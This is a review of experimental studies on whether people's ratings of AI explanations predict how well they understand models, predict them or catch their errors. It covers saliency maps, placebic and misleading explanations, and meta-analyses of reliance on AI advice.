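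One of their examples shows how an explanation can be clear and still not help. The model had judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" to be positive, and one type of explanation gave that single word as the condition for the prediction. It didn't cover reviews without the word. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", the model's answer switched to negative. Across all types of explanation, only seven of 13 responses predicted this.

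*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations in ordinary prose. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said that it is not.

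They scored each explanation in two ways. Precision is the share of related questions on which the model gives the answer that a reader would infer from the explanation:

precision = questions where the model's answer matches the reader's inference ÷ questions where the reader can infer an answer.

Generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. "People do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it has consequences for more kinds of question. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's generality and its precision.

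On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, so a reader who relied on them would mispredict the model about one time in five. People's explanations of their own answers reached 91.5%. Explanations the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than those they wrote afterwards. To check the measure, the researchers made a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

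They then asked people to judge how plausible each explanation was, taking into account whether it was factually correct and logically coherent. For each question they compared four explanations, from two models that each explained their answer once before giving it and once after. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. Different people's plausibility judgements correlated at 0.388, so they were not just noise.

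Precision scores are noisy too, because each depends on only a handful of related questions. But even if noise had cut the correlation to a quarter of its true size, the true figure would be only about 0.05. This is stronger evidence against a useful link than Hase and Bansal's wide ranges, although it concerns plausibility, and people may understand an explanation they judge implausible. Also, the people who worked out the expected answers were judging what followed from the text, whereas a regular user of GPT-4 might have learned to take its explanations less literally.

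Confidence can be just as uninformative with pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a 2017 study, 50 crowd workers looked at saliency maps, which are heatmaps over images, and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Although 52% is close to chance, people seem to have read the maps consistently, because whenever one of the two types of map conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one. They seem to have felt equally sure whether or not a map was misleading.

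### Choosing between displays

Ratings have done better when researchers used them to compare whole designs, particularly designs that differed a lot in how well people could predict the model. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest example. The study tested 199 crowd workers on an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision responded, while others could only browse fixed examples. Half of each group also saw a chart of how much each detail contributed to the decision (a "white-box" display). The other half saw only the details and the decision (a "black-box" display). A control group saw a list of the details that the algorithm considered.

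Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more, and rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. The control group got an average of 4.63 questions right and gave an average rating of 4.70. The other groups did better on both measures:

| Display | Extra questions right | Extra points of rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
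| Interactive, white-box | 2.87 | 0.69 |
| Interactive, black-box | 2.31 | 0.64 |
| Static, white-box | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Static, black-box | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactive displays raised both people's test scores and their ratings of their own understanding, while white-box displays raised only the scores. They suggest that seeing the algorithm's workings made people aware of its complexity, which led them to underestimate how well they understood it.

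On a simpler reading of the table, ratings may have tracked understanding, but too coarsely to show a small improvement. The five groups rank in the same order by rating and by score. Interacting with the algorithm added about 1.6 correct answers and 0.37 rating points, or 0.23 points for each extra answer. The white-box chart added only about 0.7 correct answers. At the same rate, it would have raised ratings by 0.15 points, which is too little to detect with about 40 people in a group.

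Participants who could change the details could also test themselves by guessing the result of a change and seeing at once whether they were right. The crowd workers in Chromik's study lowered their ratings only after similar feedback.

Using the ratings from the same experiment to choose a display would have led a manager to the best one, but there is less reason to trust them for comparing people. Participants who considered themselves good with technology rated their understanding higher but scored no better. Those with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly but did not rate their understanding higher. Choosing overseers by their ratings would therefore have tended to favor people who considered themselves good with technology.

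Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that ratings can identify the best design and still be misleading. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge people to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For a man over the limit after four drinks, the counterfactual explanation was that he would have been under it after three, and the causal explanation was that he was over it because he had drunk four. A control group learned only that he was over the limit.

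Accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Average satisfaction, summed across the questionnaire items, was 27.8 for counterfactual explanations, 25.9 for the control group and 22.8 for causal explanations. The counterfactual and causal groups therefore differed greatly in satisfaction but by only about two points in accuracy, which could be due to chance. People were, if anything, less satisfied with a causal explanation than with none. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is because the causal explanation only repeated a fact already on the screen. Trust ratings followed the same pattern as satisfaction.

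In an earlier experiment they describe, an app gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw rule-based explanations reported understanding the app better than a control group did, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation. LIME lists the features that push the model towards each answer. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. A prototype explanation shows a similar example, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that would flip the answer. The fifth type, a composite, combines the other four.

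| Explanation | Rating, film reviews | Gain in accuracy, film reviews | Rating, incomes | Gain in accuracy, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | 5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 3.8 | 5.10 | 0.3 |

The gains are in percentage points, and each has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points. Only LIME's 11.3-point gain on incomes was statistically significant, and LIME also had the highest rating for incomes. The composite came second in the ratings for incomes but last in the gains, perhaps because four explanations look more thorough than one but take more effort to use. The rank correlation between ratings and gains is 0.4 for film reviews and 0.3 for incomes, but neither is reliable with only five designs and such wide margins of error. Practice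 could also account for some of each gain, since every student took the test first without explanations and then with them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) raised that objection to Hase and Bansal's design in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and avoided the problem by giving each explanation to different people. They tested how useful six kinds of saliency map were in experiments with 1,150 participants. They divided people's accuracy at predicting an image classifier after training with the maps by accuracy after training without them. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

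The study used three image classification tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves largely by whether there was snow in the background. In the second, it sorted leaves into two botanical families that lay people could not tell apart by shape. In the third, it classified two species of fox that it often confused. Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the classifier, was the most useful method for huskies and wolves, with a usefulness score of 1.34. It scored 1.10 for leaves and 0.90 for foxes. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Saliency, a simpler method, was among the worst for huskies and wolves but joint best for leaves. Automatic scores of faithfulness did not predict which methods would be useful.

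Colin and colleagues deliberately measured performance instead of asking people whether they trusted the model, so their results are not direct evidence about ratings. But if a method's usefulness depends this much on the task, ratings would have to reflect those differences, and a high rating on one task is weak evidence that the method will help on another.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, collected both ratings and task performance. They showed 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges. Participants used the maps to judge how accurate an image classifier was. Grad-CAM helped them most, but satisfaction and trust did not differ between the three methods. The researchers had calculated that they needed 174 people to detect a fairly small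 difference, and their sample was close to that, so they probably did not miss a large difference in ratings. A developer who relied on the ratings would have had no reason to choose Grad-CAM.

Kares and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME and found it more understandable or trusted it more. Those judgments would have led to the right choice. The studies mostly used a single question, and some had people rank the methods directly. People may notice differences more easily when they see the methods side by side than when they rate one alone, but seeing them together also makes it easier to choose by appearance.

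### Knowing the model and knowing when it is wrong

People can learn something from explanations even when a simulation test finds no significant benefit. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowd workers to predict whether a model would label hotel reviews genuine or fake. None of the explanations tested significantly improved their predictions. But participants also had to edit each review to make the model less sure of its label, without changing the opinion the review expressed.

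One kind of explanation made a clear difference here. The researchers trained a simple model to imitate the original and showed people the words that counted most in the imitation. When these participants later edited reviews without any explanation, they reversed the original model's label on 31.6% of them, compared with 12.4% in the control group. They had learned some of what influenced the model, but not how those influences combined to produce a label. If ratings had reflected that partial knowledge, comparing them only with prediction scores would have wrongly suggested that they were unrelated to what participants had learned.

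The larger limitation of simulation tests is that people can get a perfect score without noticing the model's errors, as in the chessboard version of the rice puzzle. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment made no errors for people to notice.

Colin and colleagues' tasks show when knowledge of a model might help someone catch its errors. A person who learns that a classifier looks for snow can tell that it will mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf, because they already know that the background does not determine the species. Someone who learns which leaf veins a classifier uses may predict its answers equally well without knowing whether those veins are a good guide to the botanical family. In the fox task, the maps did not even help people predict the mistakes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights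 the ears of both species, the viewer still has to know which ear shape belongs to which fox.

Good performance on a simulation test may not carry over to real decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues have argued. Arora and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people worked with models that estimated property prices. Participants could predict the estimates of a model that used two features, but not those of a model that used eight. They failed to correct the mistakes of either model. Those who said they understood the simpler model could therefore have been right and still have accepted its bad estimates.

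## Experiments with empty, false or incomplete explanations

Researchers can also test a rating by making an explanation worse and seeing whether people rate it lower. If people don't lower their ratings, the rating doesn't indicate whether an explanation contains what the researchers removed.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this with decisions about when to claim Social Security, the US state pension. People who claim later get more each month but for fewer years, so the best age depends largely on how long they will live. The 189 participants chose claiming ages for ten invented people or couples and saw the best ages after each choice. A third saw nothing more. Another third also read placebic explanations from an AI agent, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The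 rest read what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that this person should claim later because they have a long lifespan and waiting increases the monthly payments. Everyone then chose ages for ten new cases without any explanations.

In this test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The gap between the actionable and placebic groups is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The advantage over no explanation is less certain because it was statistically significant for participants' bonus payments but not for their errors in years.

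Participants also rated statements from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with the agent was almost identical in the placebic and actionable groups (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations), and a statistical test ruled out a gap of half a point or more. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction scores are not enough to judge an explanation. But only one of the three statements behind this score was about the explanations; the other two were about whether participants had enjoyed the agent and working with it.

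A second set of statements, closer to rated understandability, covered whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios, made those scenarios less tough and given useful insight for later ones. The actionable group's ratings were higher by 0.30 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study with 63 people in each group would detect a true difference of that size only about 40% of the time. The researchers also could not show that the two groups' ratings were equivalent. The best estimate is that empty explanations lowered rated understanding about half as much as they lowered test performance, although the true effect on ratings could be zero.

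Among people who saw explanations, this second score correlated with test accuracy at 0.32, slightly better than readers manage with ordinary texts. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.07). However, participants saw their error after every test case and gave their ratings only at the end, so people who had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit. Seeing the results also changed people's ratings in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment. An overseer who rates an explanation before finding out whether the AI was right doesn't have this feedback. The agent in the pension experiment was also always right, so the test measured how well people had learned the task and included no AI errors for them to catch.

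Researchers on AI explanations took the idea of a placebic control from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. Langer's team asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The team suggested that people consider a reason's content carefully only when something prompts them to.

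Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The placebic version asked for her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real version explained how the algorithm used them to calculate her calorie needs and nutrition plan. Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, as did six of the ten with real explanations and two of the ten with none. Four people with real explanations strongly agreed, but nobody with placebic explanations did.

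The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose it, but four of the ten in each of the other two groups did. The groups are so small that this result is only suggestive.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, because the mere presence of an explanation may raise ratings. Researchers still use such ratings as outcomes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, people reported better understanding and more trust when charts explaining an AI system came with text written by a language model. Only a comparison with an equally long but empty text can show how much of such a rise comes from the content.

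Explanations without real substance do not always persuade people, though. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw plausible but unfaithful ("bogus") explanations of an AI's prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People may be harder to persuade when they already have an opinion, which is more common with songs than with pension rules.

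### Explanations of the wrong thing

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested plainly false explanations. In their experiment, 1,058 crowd workers guessed the ages of faces in photographs. Most could see a model's guess, and some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap. Strong maps came from the model itself and mostly highlighted the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. Spurious maps came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so these maps often highlighted the background. Random maps highlighted areas near the edge of the picture and were unrelated to any model. The guesses shown always came from the first model.

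| Map | Rating out of 7 | Average error of people's guesses, in years | Distance from the model's guess, compared with no map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not asked | 8.4 | – |
| Strong | 5.37 | 8.0 | 0.4 years closer |
| Spurious | 5.05 | 8.5 | 0.5 years further |
| Random | 4.71 | 8.7 | 0.5 years further |

The average ratings ranked the three kinds of map correctly, in the same order as people's accuracy. But the gaps were small, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The random maps still scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, so a developer who had tested only those would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

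Part of the problem may be that the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A patch of colour on a wall is easy to see but is an unreasonable basis for guessing someone's age, so a person who noticed this could have given a middling score.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, and found that faulty maps did not significantly lower it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the model's guesses were equally good whichever map came with them, so people lost nothing by ignoring a bad map. One participant said the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. Wariness would have been more useful when the model was far off. In those cases, people who saw random maps stayed further from the model's guesses than people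 who saw no map, by 1.0 years when their own guesses were good and 1.4 years when they were poor, but neither difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

There is other evidence that people react to explanations that look wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of how accurate they had seen the system to be. They were responding to how plausible the explanations were, which can also lead people to approve a system they would otherwise reject.

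Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students what a model should consider when it predicts whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and produced three sets of rules to describe it. Finally, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the descriptions, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

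| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Description with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| Description with none of these four | 70% |
| Description with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The students' comments confirm that they were mainly looking for race and gender, which is a sensible standard, but they applied it to false information. Their answers were closer to an oversight decision than to a rating, since they were approving or rejecting a system. The experiment did not test whether they would have rated the false descriptions as easier to understand.

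All three descriptions gave the same prediction as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants. This is possible because different inputs to a model can carry the same information. If two facts about people always go together, a rule that uses one will give the same answers as a rule that uses the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement "fidelity". It is weaker than faithfulness, because a description can reproduce a model's outputs without naming the inputs that the model relied on.

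A forward simulation test could miss the same gap. A student who had memorized the most popular description could have predicted about 98% of the model's decisions without knowing that it used race. A counterfactual test that changed only the defendant's race would have been more likely to reveal the model's use of race. Of six other students who could explore different descriptions of the model, such as one showing how it treated people of different races, only one said they would deploy it.

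### Reading too much into a true explanation

People can also draw wrong conclusions from an error-free explanation by inferring things it leaves open, which is known as over-interpretation. For example, a heart patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four completely accurate explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. A feature importance chart ranked the factors by how much they affected the model's predictions overall. A decision surface showed how one person's prediction would change as two factors varied. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and the fourth explanation set out the model's entire structure.

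For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a decision surface for glucose and body mass index (BMI) shows whether raising both would change the model's prediction for a person, but not whether they are the two most influential of the model's seven factors. Participants also rated how easy each explanation was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7.

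| Explanation | Ease rating, compared with model structure | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | +2.3 points | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | +1.8 points | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | +1.4 points | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | – | 50% | about 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the study's regression results.)

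Ranking the four explanations by how easy people rated them gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how well people understood what was stated. The ratings were a much worse guide to how well people recognized what was left open. With three of the four explanations, people noticed that they could not know the answer less often than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy are also more misleading.

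Because there were only four explanations, that conclusion rests mainly on the counterfactual one. People gave the model structure by far the lowest ease rating, yet they were not significantly better at spotting its limits than the limits of the two easiest explanations. The best evidence is the comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because both came with nearly the same statement about glucose and BMI, which neither explanation settled. People rated the decision surface 0.9 points easier than the counterfactual, and significantly fewer of them recognised that it did not settle the statement.

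Confidence was no better as a warning of mistakes. People who were right about what an explanation stated were more confident than those who were wrong, but for what it left open, those who were wrong were more confident, significantly so for feature importance and model structure. Understanding more of the stated information also did not prevent mistakes about what was left open.

Some of these inferences may be reasonable guesses. Two factors that can reverse a prediction probably do matter a good deal, and a participant who answered "true" may have meant "probably". But an overseer who does not know that they are guessing has no reason to check.

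In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether adding other explanations on the same screen would correct misreadings of one explanation. They interviewed nine people about an AI's decision on a credit card limit. One kind of chart showed how the applicant's score would change if a single factor varied and the others stayed the same. These charts do not show which factors mattered most to the current score, but all nine people used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge this. The added explanations did not reliably correct the mistake, because people often took an apparent agreement between two explanations as confirmation.

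The researchers therefore built a chatbot that detects when the displayed explanation cannot answer a question, tells the user why, and provides an explanation that can. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either the single-factor charts or a chart of how much each factor contributed to the applicant's score. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had the full version. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot.

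| Share of unanswerable questions that people recognised | No chatbot | Limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Single-factor charts | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full version of the chatbot, people became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just answering "cannot tell" more often. They also did better on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong. For the contribution chart, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

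Participants' ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. With about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest rise, but a developer relying on that rating would have seen little reason to build the chatbot. Ratings of detail were misleading in one comparison, where people who had learned about the limits of the contribution chart understood it better than people who had not, but rated it as less detailed. Helpfulness ratings correctly favoured the full chatbot over the limited one.

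### How often real explanations mislead

These experiments show how people respond to a flaw that researchers introduced or already knew about. They cannot show how often an overseer will meet such a flaw in practice, because the researchers chose the explanations. This limit also applies when researchers have a language model argue for a wrong answer or when they show experts a wrong explanation.

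An estimate of how often explanations mislead has to come from explanations that systems produce in ordinary use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict what the models will do. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were AI models, so people might be misled more or less often. The rate also depends on the definition of a false explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that established measures can differ on which of two explanations is more faithful.

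What a high understandability rating implies depends heavily on how many of the system's explanations are bad. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of people said they understood the AI with the best heatmaps, and 37% said so with the worst. Suppose people say they understand good and bad explanations at those same rates. If 7% of a system's explanations are bad, about 4.5% of the ones people say they understand will be bad. If half are bad, that share rises to 39%. A provider who reports high ratings without knowing how often the system's explanations mislead is therefore missing the more important figure.

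## Experiments in accepting or rejecting AI advice

Overseers have to accept or reject an AI's answer more often than they have to predict it. Researchers have run many experiments on this kind of decision, and several meta-analyses pool the results.

### What the meta-analyses measure

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases with an AI's help. To isolate the effect of explanations, it compared people who saw only the AI's answer with people who also saw an explanation. Across the 7,706 participants in this comparison, explanations raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

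The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it were 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would equal about 1.4 points. With a gain of that size, a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who did not about 52.5% of the time.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies at low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those at high risk. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Haag also pooled accuracy, not discrimination, so some of the gain from explanations could simply reflect people accepting more advice.

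Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) compared people working with an AI to the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change that. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and found that feedback may matter. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the credible interval included zero. Only ten of the studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap.

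*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. Atf and Lewis call this moderate, though it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust.

None of these meta-analyses pools the correlation between people's ratings and their decisions, and there seems to be no other that does. Explanations could slightly raise both trust and accuracy even if more trusting people don't make better decisions. The closest meta-analysis is *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, which examines how trust relates to where people look. Earlier observations suggested that people who trust an automated system more may look at it less. Evidence on how ratings relate to decisions has to come from individual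 experiments.

### Trust, preference and understanding on the same task

Researchers often cite *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) as evidence against ratings in general. In its main experiment, 102 crowd workers judged from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the answers of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and 65 saw the same AI's answers with explanations.

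Those 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, for 12 plates each. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, and people had to apply what they knew about each ingredient. Either kind could expose a mistake. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a careful reader could see that the example photographs showed a different dish.

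| | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Share of people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People accepted 37% of the AI's wrong answers with example-based explanations and 52% with rule-based ones. Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, was 41 points with examples and 29 with rules. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at about 74% with examples and 73% with rules (calculated from the table), because the AI was right on three quarters of the plates.

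People trusted one design more and preferred it, even though it let more errors through, but their rated understanding did not differ significantly between the two designs. They gave this rating after every plate, in response to the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation". A developer who relied on it would have missed a real difference in error detection but would not have been led to choose the worse design.

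People who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than people who got advice without them (3.84 against 3.67) and were more accurate (74% against 68%), which gives some support to using rated understanding as a predictor. Both differences are less certain than they look, because only 19 people got advice without explanations and the tests appear to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. The experiment is still good evidence against choosing a design by trust or preference, but only weak evidence against choosing one by rated understandability.

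Buçinca and colleagues also gave 183 other people a simulation task with the same plates. These participants knew the true fat content and used the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. They got 64% right with either kind of explanation, so one could not have predicted from this task that examples would be better for catching errors. Their ratings were the reverse of those in the main experiment. They trusted the example-based AI more, and 62% preferred it.

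The researchers suggest that effort explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's decision forced people to use the explanations, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. People making their own decisions could skip a demanding explanation and go along with the AI, and may even have taken the difficulty as a sign of competence. Eleven people who did the decision task while thinking aloud partly fit this account. Eight of them preferred examples and ten found examples easier to understand, much like the people who predicted the AI's decisions. Yet finding examples easier did not stop them from agreeing with wrong advice more often when it came with examples.

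This simulation test was also weaker than the ones Hase and Bansal used, because people could see the explanation for each plate while they predicted the model's answer. The result shows that one popular shortcut can mislead, but other tests of how well people predict a model may still help in choosing a display.

It also does not show that examples generally help people resist bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to correct their own wrong answers with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones, but less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Haag found no significant difference in accuracy between example-based, feature-attribution and counterfactual explanations.

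### When ratings and decisions improve together

Some experiments do find both higher ratings and better decisions for the same explanation design. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its own verdict, and LIME, the feature-attribution method described earlier, highlighted the words that had most influenced that verdict. The researchers then greyed out highlighted words that people considered irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

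In the first study, 118 participants judged 20 reviews. Those who had first told the researchers which words they considered relevant reported a better understanding of how the AI made its predictions, but their accuracy did not change significantly. If anything, one group accepted slightly more of the AI's errors.

That result is weak evidence of another failure of ratings, because everyone saw the same 20 reviews and most of the mistakes fell on two of them. In the second study, with 161 participants, the researchers used the judgements of people in the first study to choose which words to grey out. Among participants who saw the original 20 reviews, rated understanding rose without a significant change in accuracy. Among those who saw reviews drawn at random for each person, rated understanding also rose, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%.

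Because the AI was right on exactly half the reviews, these figures also imply that people accepted about 94% of its right answers with the original explanations and 95% with the selective ones. Discrimination therefore rose from 49 to 64 points, which means people became better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious.

The ratings led to the same conclusion in both studies, but the measured benefit depended on which reviews participants saw. Ratings and decisions can therefore appear mismatched because decisions were tested on too few cases. Adding participants does not solve this if they all see the same few errors.

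The improvement is harder to interpret as a gain in understanding. The display drew attention away from the greyed-out words, even though they had influenced the AI's answer. It probably helped because people removed words that had misled the AI. On reviews the AI got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Participants may have learned more about the review than about the model, and the researchers did not test whether participants could predict what the model would do.

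*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on two tasks. One was Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which a person works out the missing panel of a pattern. The other was logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each person answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six, and each display had 20 participants. Besides the AI's answer, some participants saw the probability it gave to each option and others read an explanation.

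| Task and display | Rated understanding, out of 5 | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 4.21 | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Visual puzzles, language-model explanation | 4.10 | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 4.40 | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 3.85 | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 3.26 | 55.0% | 35.0% |

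On the LSAT questions, displays rated higher for understanding also produced higher accuracy, which was 72.5% with language-model explanations, 55.5% with expert explanations and 47.0% with probabilities. On the visual puzzles, people also corrected the most errors with the top-rated display. But they corrected the fewest with the language-model explanations, which were rated within 0.11 points of the top display. They corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers with those explanations, compared with 30 of 80 with probabilities.

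The difference in corrections on the visual puzzles was not quite statistically significant across all the displays. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so people faced different errors. To correct an answer, people had to find the right one as well as reject the AI's, which was hard because people working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Even so, a score above 4 out of 5 did not guarantee that people would correct errors.

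Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy in an earlier experiment by the same team. Twenty-seven people answered visual puzzles alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%.

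### Knowing the model but missing its mistakes

If ratings don't predict decisions, they may be inaccurate, or they may accurately measure a kind of understanding that doesn't help with the decision. Papantonis and Belle (2023) collected enough measures in *Why not both?* to distinguish these possibilities. Their 112 participants judged whether people in census data earned more than $100,000 a year. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing output from a model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, and a third saw both of these and how reliable the model was for each kind of prediction. The fourth saw all of this plus feature attributions, both for the individual case and for the model in general.

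People who saw explanations learned a good deal about the model from them. In a test at the end, they were better than the other groups at naming the most important features, saying which change would reverse a prediction, and predicting the model's output. 64.3% of them correctly named the feature that mattered most in one particular case, and nobody in the other groups did. But the people who saw explanations were no better at judging whether a prediction was right.

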